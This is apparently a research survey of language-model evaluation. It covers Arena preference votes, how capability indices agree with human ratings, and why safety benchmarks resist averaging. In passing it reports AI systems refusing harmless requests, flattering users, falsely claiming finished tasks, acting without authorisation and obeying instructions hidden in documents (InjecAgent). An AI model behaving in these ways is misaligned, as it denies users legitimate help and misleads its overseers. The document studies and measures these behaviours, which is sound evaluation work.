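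Arena's main response has been a separate Expert leaderboard, which uses the 5.5% of prompts that need the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning. Because Arena selects these prompts by difficulty, the people voting on the responses may not know the correct answers. For example, a hard legal question may come from a lawyer or from someone who can't afford to hire one.

### Who votes, and on what

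Arena's prompts reflect its visitors' interests. Jung and colleagues classified about 30% of them as being about software development or AI. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers the same period, classified 26% as coding, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics, and found that slightly more than half of all prompts were in English.

Some votes contain almost no information. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", yet voters chose a winner in 79% of them. Another 205 were a popular trick question, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Arena's filter for repeated prompts reduces the influence of such questions, but voters can still make arbitrary choices on prompts that appear only once.

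The mix of prompts affects the ranking. Jung and colleagues compared the overall order with the order in each of 53 categories. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. Arena publishes separate rankings for subjects and occupations, which are useful to readers who know which one to use.

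Rankings depend on who votes as well as on the prompts. Suppose software developers prefer Model A to Model B 65% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. If developers cast 30% of the votes, A wins 51% overall. If they cast 5%, A wins 46% and drops behind B. A leaderboard's operators can correct for this only if they know who the voters are.

### Does each user have a different ranking?

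Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, argue that the overall ranking is misleading for most people. They ranked the models separately from the votes of each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes in a 2023 dataset, then compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, but 0.43 with Elo ratings calculated from the same votes.

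Much of this disagreement could come from having so few votes per person. The average user submitted 59 prompts. Since each vote involves two models and there were 20 models, that is about six votes per model, and the standard error of each score is over 140 points. If all users had exactly the same taste, the correlation between one user's ranking and the true one would be roughly:

spread of true scores ÷ √(spread² + standard error²)

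The spread is the standard deviation of the models' true scores. The table assumes a spread of either 100 or 150 points.

| Votes by one user | Votes per model | Standard error | Expected correlation, spread of 100 | Expected correlation, spread of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (the minimum) | 2.5 | 220 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 59 (the average) | 5.9 | 143 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 380 (the maximum) | 38 | 56 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

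If these users had identical tastes, the correlation would therefore be about 0.4 to 0.7 for most of them. The Elo result of 0.43 is at the low end of that range, so their tastes may differ, but the result is weak evidence that they do.

Noise of this size cannot explain the Bradley-Terry result, which should also have been around 0.5. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry scores capture individual preferences that Elo smooths towards the overall ranking. But they calculated each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, so the overall ranking could not have influenced them. The Bradley-Terry calculation may be unreliable with so little data. Without a correction, a model that wins its only vote gets an infinitely high score and ranks above one that wins nine out of ten. Good models win more often, though, so even these distorted scores should show some positive correlation,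 and there may also be an error in the calculation.

A better test would split each user's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If a user's two rankings matched each other more closely than they matched other users' rankings, the differences would be personal. Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict their Elo ratings, with 35% less error than predicting the average for everyone. However, they measured this on only 18 users and used results from the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction model. The category rankings from Jung and colleagues pool many people's votes and are stronger evidence that one ranking doesn't suit every use.

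### Reaching other people

The French government runs a blind comparison site, compar:IA, to collect preferences from French speakers. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French, compared with 1.5% in an early dataset from the Chatbot Arena team. The site has published a Bradley-Terry ranking since November 2025 and updates it every week.

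The French site reaches different people from Arena, but they are still volunteers. Schools and universities use it heavily, which may be why science, technology and education account for 32% of the prompts. Users don't need an account, and the site doesn't collect details such as age or occupation. This protects their privacy but makes it impossible to weight the votes to match the French population. Termignon and colleagues call the ranking indicative, not a formal benchmark. If a model ranks higher there than on Arena, the reason could be how well it handles French, the school-related prompts or the voters' tastes.

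Recruiting a sample that matches the population by age, education and occupation would solve the problem of unrepresentative voters, but it might make the prompts less realistic, because paid participants may have no question of their own to ask. Commercial rivals have also begun to describe their voters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the distribution of the leaderboard's users and prompts, and the ranking also uses a form of style control.

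### What researchers say about leaderboards

Interviews about leaderboards give a different kind of evidence from vote counts. For *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), Sadeghi interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. All eight said they preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed benchmarks. They found the votes easier to understand and closer to real use, and seven knew that developers can train models for fixed tests. Five also mentioned that people can manipulate votes.

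The paper's main conclusion is that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough way to narrow down their choices. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that five of them had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Some were probably reacting to examples the interviewer had shown them. Eight people are also too few to estimate how common any opinion is among researchers.

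The interviews are more informative about how people choose models. Seven of the eight people interviewed relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and others they trusted, and one put the share at 90%. Seven also tested models themselves. If a survey asked such people to name the best model, their answers would therefore reflect both word of mouth and their own experience, which would depend partly on what they had expected. Blind votes avoid most of the influence of word of mouth, but each is based on a few minutes with two answers rather than months of use.

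Seven interviewees wanted leaderboards to show costs, and four wanted to know who the voters were. Both requests are reasonable and could be met without changing how the votes are counted.

### Refusals and flattery

Preference votes are a poor measure of safety because the person who made a request also judges the response. If someone asks for help harassing a neighbour, the neighbour can't vote on the response. Some users may be testing the models and reward a refusal, but a user who wanted the help will probably vote for the model that gave it.

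Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and a safe model refuses them all and loses every one of those votes to an otherwise equal model that complies. The safe model wins 49.5% of votes overall, which puts it about 3 rating points behind. A model that wrongly refuses 5% of harmless prompts, and loses those votes, falls about 17 points behind. Only the second kind of refusal is a fault, but a low score doesn't show which kind caused it.

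The Arena data contain little direct evidence on how refusals fare. In the political and historical disputes that Jung and colleagues examined, only 22 of 2,316 answers were refusals, too few to estimate a win rate, and 17 of those were about China.

The evidence on tone is better. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to classify answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point rating lead. Adjusting for tone and emojis as well as formatting lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and Meta's customised Llama 4 entry and raised Claude 3.7's. As with longer answers, the very positive ones may also have been better in other ways.

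Cheerfulness, flattery and agreeing with a user who is wrong are three different things. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a model to insult them for fun. Voters may therefore be rewarding models for following instructions, whatever the tone.

Votes on political questions come closer to testing whether people prefer answers they agree with. In 81 votes between an answer that took a side and one that presented several views, the one-sided answer won 54% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44% to 65%. But nobody recorded the voters' own views, so this doesn't show whether they rewarded agreement. Researchers could test this properly by asking users for their opinion first, then showing them two equally well-written answers, only one of which agreed with them. Repeating the test on questions where users have the facts wrong would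 show how many votes a model loses by correcting them.

Arena has started to use other evidence for such questions. In October 2026, it introduced an Alignment Index, which searches records of AI agents at work for unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having finished a task. Measures of behaviour also need checking. Until September, Arena's score for how well an agent responds to correction counted only turns after a user had corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit.

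## How closely do capability indices agree with human preferences, and what does agreement show?

Capability indices agree closely with human votes when models differ widely in strength, but much less closely when models are similar. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the Epoch Capabilities Index with Arena scores for 53 models and found a correlation of 0.93 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.96). Its audit had found that academic papers usually test models well behind the best available, and the comparison checked whether that result depended on using Epoch's scale.

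Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a correlation of only 0.75 between the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Arena across 20 models. They were studying which tasks AI models prefer to do, and compared the index with six other measures to check whether their results depended on using it. The index correlated most strongly, at 0.97, with GPQA Diamond and with Artificial Analysis' own coding index. The Intelligence Index still included GPQA Diamond when the paper came out in August, which makes that correlation less impressive.

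With 20 models, a rough 95% interval around a correlation of 0.75 runs from 0.45 to 0.90, so part of the gap between the two indices may be due to chance. The Artificial Analysis index also relies heavily on long practical tasks, which people rarely encounter when comparing two chat answers. That could lower its agreement with Arena, though this explanation is untested.

Other papers compare Arena with individual benchmarks or with new ways of combining them. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) examines several automatic substitutes for human voting. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use an AI judge, MixEval checks answers against known ones, and IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, mostly about format. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer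 version of Arena-Hard. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reduces 44 benchmarks to eight underlying skills, and *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a composite to predict Arena scores.

| Compared with Arena | Models | Date | Measure | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 53 | April 2026 | Pearson | 0.93 | Gringras and Salahshoor |
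| | | | Spearman | 0.92 | |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 20 | August 2026 | Spearman | 0.75 | Wang and colleagues |
| IFEval | 23 | April 2025 | Spearman | 0.92 | Liu and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | 23 | April 2025 | Spearman | 0.91 | |
| MixEval | 23 | April 2025 | Spearman | 0.82 | |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 23 | April 2025 | Spearman | 0.75 | |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 22 | March 2026 | Kendall | 0.48 | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
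| Average of 44 benchmarks | 13 | 2025 | Spearman | 0.86 | Maimon and colleagues |
| Average of eight skills | 13 | 2025 | Spearman | 0.73 | |
| Chatbot Arena Estimate | about 9 | April 2025 | Pearson | 0.92 | Spangher and colleagues |
| MMLU | about 12 | April 2025 | Pearson | 0.77 | |

The dates are those of the Arena data where known, and publication dates otherwise. The model counts in the last two rows are estimates from the published p-values.

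### Why the figures differ

Besides Spearman's rank correlation, the table uses two other measures. Pearson's correlation is high when the scores lie close to a straight line, and Kendall's τ counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 0.48 means that the two rankings put 74% of pairs in the same order. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67, so Arena-Hard v2.0 agrees with Arena more closely than the τ of 0.48 makes it appear, but less closely than the older version did.

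Arena-Hard also saves money by comparing every model with a single "anchor" model instead of with all the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 anchors, and agreement with voters (τ) ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the rest. The shortcut still explains little of the disagreement with voters, because the anchor-based rankings agreed at 0.90, on average, with the same AI judge's ranking from all possible pairs. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from differences between the judge and the voters, or between the benchmark's prompts and Arena's.

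**Range restriction** has a larger effect. Almost any test can tell a very weak model from a very strong one, so including both raises the correlation. As an illustration, suppose an index and Arena correlate at 0.90 across all models. The index then accounts for 0.90², or 81%, of the variance in Arena scores, and other things account for 19%. Now take only the top models, and suppose that their index scores spread a third as widely. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the 81 shrinks to 9, while the 19 stays the same:

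correlation among the top models = √(9 ÷ (9 + 19)) = 0.57

The two ratings are as accurate as before, but the differences between models are now smaller relative to the noise.

The same thing happens in real data. In the scores that Liu and colleagues published, Arena-Hard correlates with Arena at 0.91 across all 23 models but at only 0.34 among the ten that Arena voters ranked highest. Gemini 1.5 Flash came third of those ten on Arena-Hard and ninth with voters, while Llama 3.1 405B came ninth on Arena-Hard and fifth with voters. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the figure for all 23 would give someone choosing between leading models too much confidence in Arena-Hard.

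Liu and colleagues also found that every benchmark they tested correlated less with Arena than its developers had reported at release, especially AlpacaEval and MixEval. They suggest that the newer, stronger models were harder to rank. Alternatively, developers may have adjusted their benchmarks until they matched Arena on the models available at the time, in which case some of the original agreement was luck and disappeared with new models. The published correlations are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

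**Release dates** also raise correlations, because both ratings rise over time, as scores on Epoch's benchmarks do. A partial correlation removes the part that a third measure, here the date, accounts for. When both ratings correlate equally with date, the formula is:

partial correlation = (correlation between the ratings − (correlation with date)²) ÷ (1 − (correlation with date)²)

For example, suppose two ratings correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.85 each with release date. The partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.7225) ÷ (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28. This result is sensitive to the assumed values. If each rating correlated at 0.75 with date, it would be 0.54.

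Wang and colleagues compared six measures, including release date, with the Artificial Analysis index. Arena had the lowest correlation of the six, at 0.75, so a model's release date predicted its index score at least as well as human votes did.

Adjusting for date can also remove real agreement, because newer models are usually better. In the example, 0.80 describes how well the ratings agree about progress over the years. The 0.28 describes how well they agree about models of the same age, which is mostly what a buyer needs to know.

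**Style and language** also affect agreement. Without its own adjustment for length, AlpacaEval had a correlation with Arena of 0.84 before Arena controlled for style and 0.76 after. The correlation for MixEval, which uses questions with known answers, rose from 0.73 to 0.82. This suggests that AlpacaEval's AI judge favors some of the same styles as Arena's voters, and that this accounts for part of their agreement.

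*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared Basque, Spanish and English benchmarks with human votes on answers in Basque. Basque benchmarks correlated with the votes at more than 0.80, while Spanish ones showed no correlation on average. Some Spanish and English benchmarks had large negative correlations, because models that had improved in Basque had become worse in the other languages. A figure for agreement with human preferences therefore means little unless the language and the kind of prompt are given with it.

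### What agreement can support

Agreement between two ratings is most informative when they work in different ways. Most tests in Epoch's index have correct answers, while Arena has no answer key, so a shared scoring method can hardly explain their correlation of 0.93. The correlation is good evidence that both measure something in common, probably general capability, though part of it must come from both ratings rising over time.

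Agreement between similar methods is weaker evidence than agreement between different ones. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected 795 human votes on ten models and compared the ratings with benchmarks. The ratings correlated most strongly with WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), which both use an AI judge to rate chat answers, much as a voter would. The correlation with GPQA, which consists of science questions, was 0.77.

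Measures can agree closely without measuring quality. IFEval mainly tests whether models follow formatting instructions, yet it matched Arena's ranking as closely as Epoch's whole index did, at 0.92. This is probably because better models are also better at following instructions, so IFEval scores track many abilities that the test doesn't cover. A developer who trained a model only to follow formatting instructions would raise its IFEval score without improving those other abilities.

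Maimon and colleagues found an even closer match, a correlation of about 0.97, between Arena and HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. This was the highest correlation among 44 benchmarks and was based on only 13 models, so it is probably partly due to chance.

The same paper shows how hard it is to use agreement as a test of quality. Maimon and colleagues treat it as a strength of their method that its average skill score correlates with Arena at 0.73, compared with 0.28 for a rival statistical method. But by that standard, a plain average of the benchmarks would be better than either, at 0.86. They object that this agreement comes from a narrow group of tasks that suit Arena. They may well be right, but if so, a higher correlation with Arena does not by itself make a method better.

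Even when the correlation is high, individual models can also have Arena scores far from those the index predicts. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 13% of the variance unexplained. If Arena scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, a model would typically score about 36 points above or below its predicted score. Two models with identical index scores would typically differ by about 50 points, enough for the higher-rated one to win 57% of the votes between them.

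For some purposes, the ratings are close enough to replace one another. When Gringras and Salahshoor repeated their audit with Arena scores and with the Artificial Analysis index, the typical paper still tested a model behind the best available. Another of their results depended on the scale. Among papers that tested a lesser model when its developer also had a stronger one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o, the median gap between the two models was 12.6 points on Epoch's scale and 112 on Arena's, but zero on Artificial Analysis'. They do not identify the cause. Even ratings that correlate highly overall can lead to different answers to a narrower question, so researchers need to repeat each analysis with another scale.

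### When a benchmark copies the votes

Agreement with human preferences shows much less when a benchmark was built to produce it. Spangher and colleagues wanted a quick and cheap way to estimate a model's Arena score. They combined several benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, tried a few ways of averaging the results, and kept the one that correlated best with Arena. They reported its correlation of 0.92, against 0.77 for the knowledge test MMLU, as "validating its reliability for real-world LLM evaluation".

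The data also do not establish that the new composite predicts Arena better than MMLU does. Spangher and colleagues evaluated 14 models, but the p-values imply that the composite's correlation of 0.92 covers only about nine of them and MMLU's correlation of 0.77 about twelve. The 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.66 to 0.98 for the composite and 0.35 to 0.93 for MMLU.

Choosing the best of several formulas further inflates the reported correlation. Suppose five formulas each have a true correlation of 0.80 with Arena, and someone tests each on nine models. If the errors were independent, the highest of the five results would average about 0.92. In practice, the formulas all use the same models and benchmark answers, so their errors are largely shared and the inflation is smaller. A fair test would choose the formula using one set of models and calculate the correlation on others, ideally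 ones released later.

Tuning a composite to Arena is reasonable if the aim is to predict Arena, and the name Chatbot Arena Estimate makes that aim clear. The reasoning becomes circular when the match is treated as evidence of quality. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions don't resemble the way people use AI models. They say the strong correlation with Arena mitigates this, but they chose the formula to get that correlation. A composite that predicted Arena perfectly would also reproduce its voters' mistakes, such as preferring a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

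*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reweights individual benchmark questions so that the resulting ranking matches a chosen set of preferences. The study used 21,065 questions and 4,364 models, which makes a chance match much less likely. But the preferences came from reward models, which are AI models that score answers as a stand-in for human judgment. A close match would show that the benchmark reflects the reward models' preferences, which might differ from people's.

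### What disagreement can mean

An index and a vote may disagree because the index doesn't test something people value, such as clear explanations. The publisher should then add a test for it. If voters instead missed errors that the index counted, the publisher should trust the index over the votes. If the two used different kinds of prompts, both ratings may be right about different uses.

The skills that Maimon and colleagues identified offer one way to look for the cause. They applied factor analysis to the results of 60 models, then compared each skill with Arena scores for the 13 models that were on both lists:

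| Skill | Correlation with Arena | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 | Voters reward it |
| Specialist knowledge | 0.65 | Voters reward it |
| Understanding long documents | 0.42 | Voters' prompts rarely need it |
| Social and ethical judgment | 0.39 | Voters' prompts rarely need it |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 | Voters overlook it |
| Following instructions | 0.25 | Voters' prompts rarely need it |
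| Precision | 0.12 | Voters overlook it |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 | Voters penalise it |

(Entailment here means judging whether one sentence follows from another.)

The low correlation for precision fits the idea that voters miss errors. Checking a number or a summary against its source takes work, and as the Arena data on mathematics showed, voters often choose a wrong answer over a right one. The result for long documents fits the idea that the prompts differ, since few visitors to Arena paste in a long report to test two models. But the correlations alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because a skill that voters overlook and a skill that their prompts never require would both have a correlation near zero. Maimon and colleagues chose between the explanations by considering what each skill involves, which is reasonable but does not test either one.

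Thirteen models are also too few to draw much from the middle of the table. Only the top two results and the bottom one are stronger than about 0.55, the level at which a rank correlation can be distinguished from chance. The method is designed to produce uncorrelated skills. If the skills were uncorrelated among these 13 models, the squares of the eight correlations could add up to only about 1. They add up to 2.1, so some of the skills must be correlated in this group. The results for general language understanding and specialist knowledge may therefore reflect the same thing.

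The negative result is the most striking, but its explanation is doubtful. Maimon and colleagues suggest that models good at entailment and avoiding bias give cautious, rigid answers that voters dislike, but Arena's voters never saw the answers to those tests. The models that scored highest on this skill included Falcon-7B-Instruct and two versions of Koala, which are old and small, so voters may have disliked them for other reasons. Showing voters a cautious and a less cautious answer from the same model would test the explanation directly.

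A further limitation is that the eight skills all come from benchmarks, so the analysis can't find qualities that voters care about but no benchmark measures. Evidence on those qualities has to come from the voters. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared a large benchmark for audio models with users' satisfaction and found a correlation of 0.85. It also analysed users' comments and suggests that users may value different qualities from those benchmarks measure. That is plausible, but with only seven models the confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.98, so the shortfall from a perfect correlation could be noise.

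*RSI Arena* reports a correlation of 0.73 between overall benchmark progress and human ratings, but correlations of only 0.10 and −0.30 for the competition-mathematics tests AIME and HMMT. With ten models, neither of these two is distinguishable from zero. The three models that voters rated lowest often gave short answers. A model can improve on a mathematics benchmark by reasoning for longer and then stating only the result, and voters may mark it down for that brevity. The same change would then raise its benchmark score and lower its human rating, even though both are accurate about what they measure.

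Some disagreements may come from how publishers build their indices. Epoch uses a model's best result on each benchmark across all settings, including reasoning effort levels, while a voter sees an answer from only one setting. Gringras and Salahshoor add that the index may underrate models specialised for medicine, law or education, because its benchmarks don't directly cover those fields. It may also underrate older models that Epoch never retested under comparable conditions.

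A better test would separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could take the prompts on which an index and the voters disagree most about two models, and have experts mark the answers without seeing the models' names. If the voters' favourite made more errors, the voters probably missed them. If both models were equally accurate, the voters' reasons might reveal a quality that the index doesn't measure. Researchers could then show voters the models' answers to the index's own questions. If the voters sided with the index on those, the disagreement came from the prompts.

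## Can safety benchmarks be averaged into one safety score?

Safety benchmarks have too little in common for their average to measure how safe a model is in general. Models that do well on one capability benchmark mostly do well on the others, so a model's average score roughly indicates how it does on each. Some safety benchmarks, however, are almost unrelated to one another, and others conflict, so that models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

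### What eight benchmarks have in common

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They used IRT, the method behind Epoch's index, to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis to find how few underlying traits could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

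A single trait explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Two traits explained 69%, and three explained 77%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it took three traits to explain about as much of the variance in safety as one factor explained in capability.

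| Trait | Benchmarks | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Models score higher on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB when they refuse harmful requests, and higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so strict models tend to do well on the first two and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

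A benchmark's label is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but its results group with TruthfulQA's. The names of the traits are also uncertain, because the scoring method may have produced some of the grouping. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the first group and none of the others, and only the two in the third group rely on matching set phrases. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format can make benchmarks agree. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help show whether that happened here.

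The number of traits is also uncertain. One analysis of the individual questions favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as firm. The conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is better established, because Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse correlation between scores on the two kinds of test.

### Benchmarks that point in opposite directions

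Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built several composites from the eight benchmarks and calculated the average correlation between the benchmarks in each one. They also tested how well 25 questions, chosen to suit each model, reproduced the full composite's ranking.

| Composite | Average correlation between members | Match with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, as published | −0.18 | 0.79 |
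| The same three, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | +0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | +0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | +0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | +0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, as published | +0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |

The first two rows contain the same answers to the same questions. As published, the three correlations average (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) ÷ 3 = −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard changes the sign of two of them, which raises the average to (0.89 + 0.67 + 0.77) ÷ 3 = 0.78. The same reversal also helped the composite of all eight, raising its match with the full ranking from 0.65 to 0.82 when 25 questions were picked at random.

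Reversing OR-Bench-Hard to align it with the other two tests makes the composite more consistent, but it also rewards models for refusing harmless requests. The resulting score is a good measure of a model's strictness, but not of its safety. Leaving OR-Bench-Hard as published rewards the right behaviour on all three tests, but much of the information about strictness cancels out.

The published directions have another problem, which an example with invented scores shows:

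| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average of the three tests | Average of the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 50 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 50 |
| Tells requests apart | 70 | 70 | 55 | 65 | 62.5 |

The model that refuses everything is useless, but it has the highest average because two of the three tests reward refusing and only one rewards answering. To beat it, a model that refuses 70% of harmful requests would have to answer more than 60% of the harmless ones. The last column averages the two refusal tests first, then gives refusing and answering equal weight. Both models whose behavior doesn't depend on the request now score 50, and the model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones scores highest.

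The full set is also imbalanced because five of its eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests. A model that refused everything would therefore get at least 62.5 from a plain average of percentage scores. Safety benchmarks for AI agents have a similar imbalance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 of them and found that 24 measured only safety. Twelve reported usefulness separately, three combined it with safety in one score, and one tested for excessive refusal.

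### A constant answer that beats real models

A similar problem can arise inside a single benchmark. R-Judge gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

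A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang et al.) used a version of the benchmark in which 301 of 571 records were unsafe. This gives a p of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690, which is higher than that of five of the 21 models tested. If 90% of the records were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.95.

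The five models it beat scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Two other models had almost the same F1 but very different success rates on safe records. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of them, yet its published accuracy figures imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, separates the two clearly, with 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.50 for giving every record the same answer.

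Wang and colleagues also tested the models on AgentHarm and on InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the material it reads. They tested only five models on a fourth benchmark, AgentDojo. The table shows four of the 18 models that completed the other three benchmarks, with a plain average added. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | R-Judge (safe records recognised) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Average |
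|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

Each benchmark has a different winner among the 18 models, and the winner on AgentHarm came last on R-Judge. GPT-4.1 nano has a higher average than Claude 3 Haiku and would be the better choice for an agent that reads untrusted web pages, but it completed much more of the harmful work users asked for. The average would therefore mislead a firm worried mainly about malicious customers. Li and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in where the pressure on a model comes from. Training a model to refuse a user's harmful request may do little to protect it from instructions hidden in a document.

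Llama's high AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. But incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on GPQA and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

On InjecAgent, Llama gave a valid answer in 116 of 300 cases. Its safety score is 32% if the invalid answers are excluded, 12% if they count as successful attacks and 74% if they count as safe. This choice could change Llama's rank in a composite more than any real difference in safety.

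Wang and colleagues saw a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm among seven models, but no longer saw it among 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation for all 18 was +0.02, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they removed one developer's models at a time.

### When a safety score tracks capability

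Capability confounding occurs when a model's greater capability raises or lowers its safety score, whether or not the model is safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first large study of it in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score using principal component analysis, the method Epoch used to find "Claudiness". Across 26 chat models, they calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. Every safety benchmark is scored so that higher means safer.

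| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, enough information given | Answering correctly | 0.77 |
| BBQ, too little information given | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts that get around safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
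| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. For instance, a developer could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and take credit for safety research it didn't do.

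The formula for a score can cause the confounding. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, but one is always 60% sure and the other always 90% sure:

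- 60% sure: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- 90% sure: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The second model has a much better score only because it answers more questions correctly. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that compares only stated confidence with actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.20.

A safety score that correlates with capability can still be accurate. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whether because of safety training or size, and people who rely on its answers benefit either way. But the correlation undermines the claim that the developer has made the model safer than its capability alone would.

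Another problem with averaging is that more capable models tend to get better safety scores on ETHICS but worse ones on WMDP. An average of the two could stay level while models learned more about both ethics and weapons.

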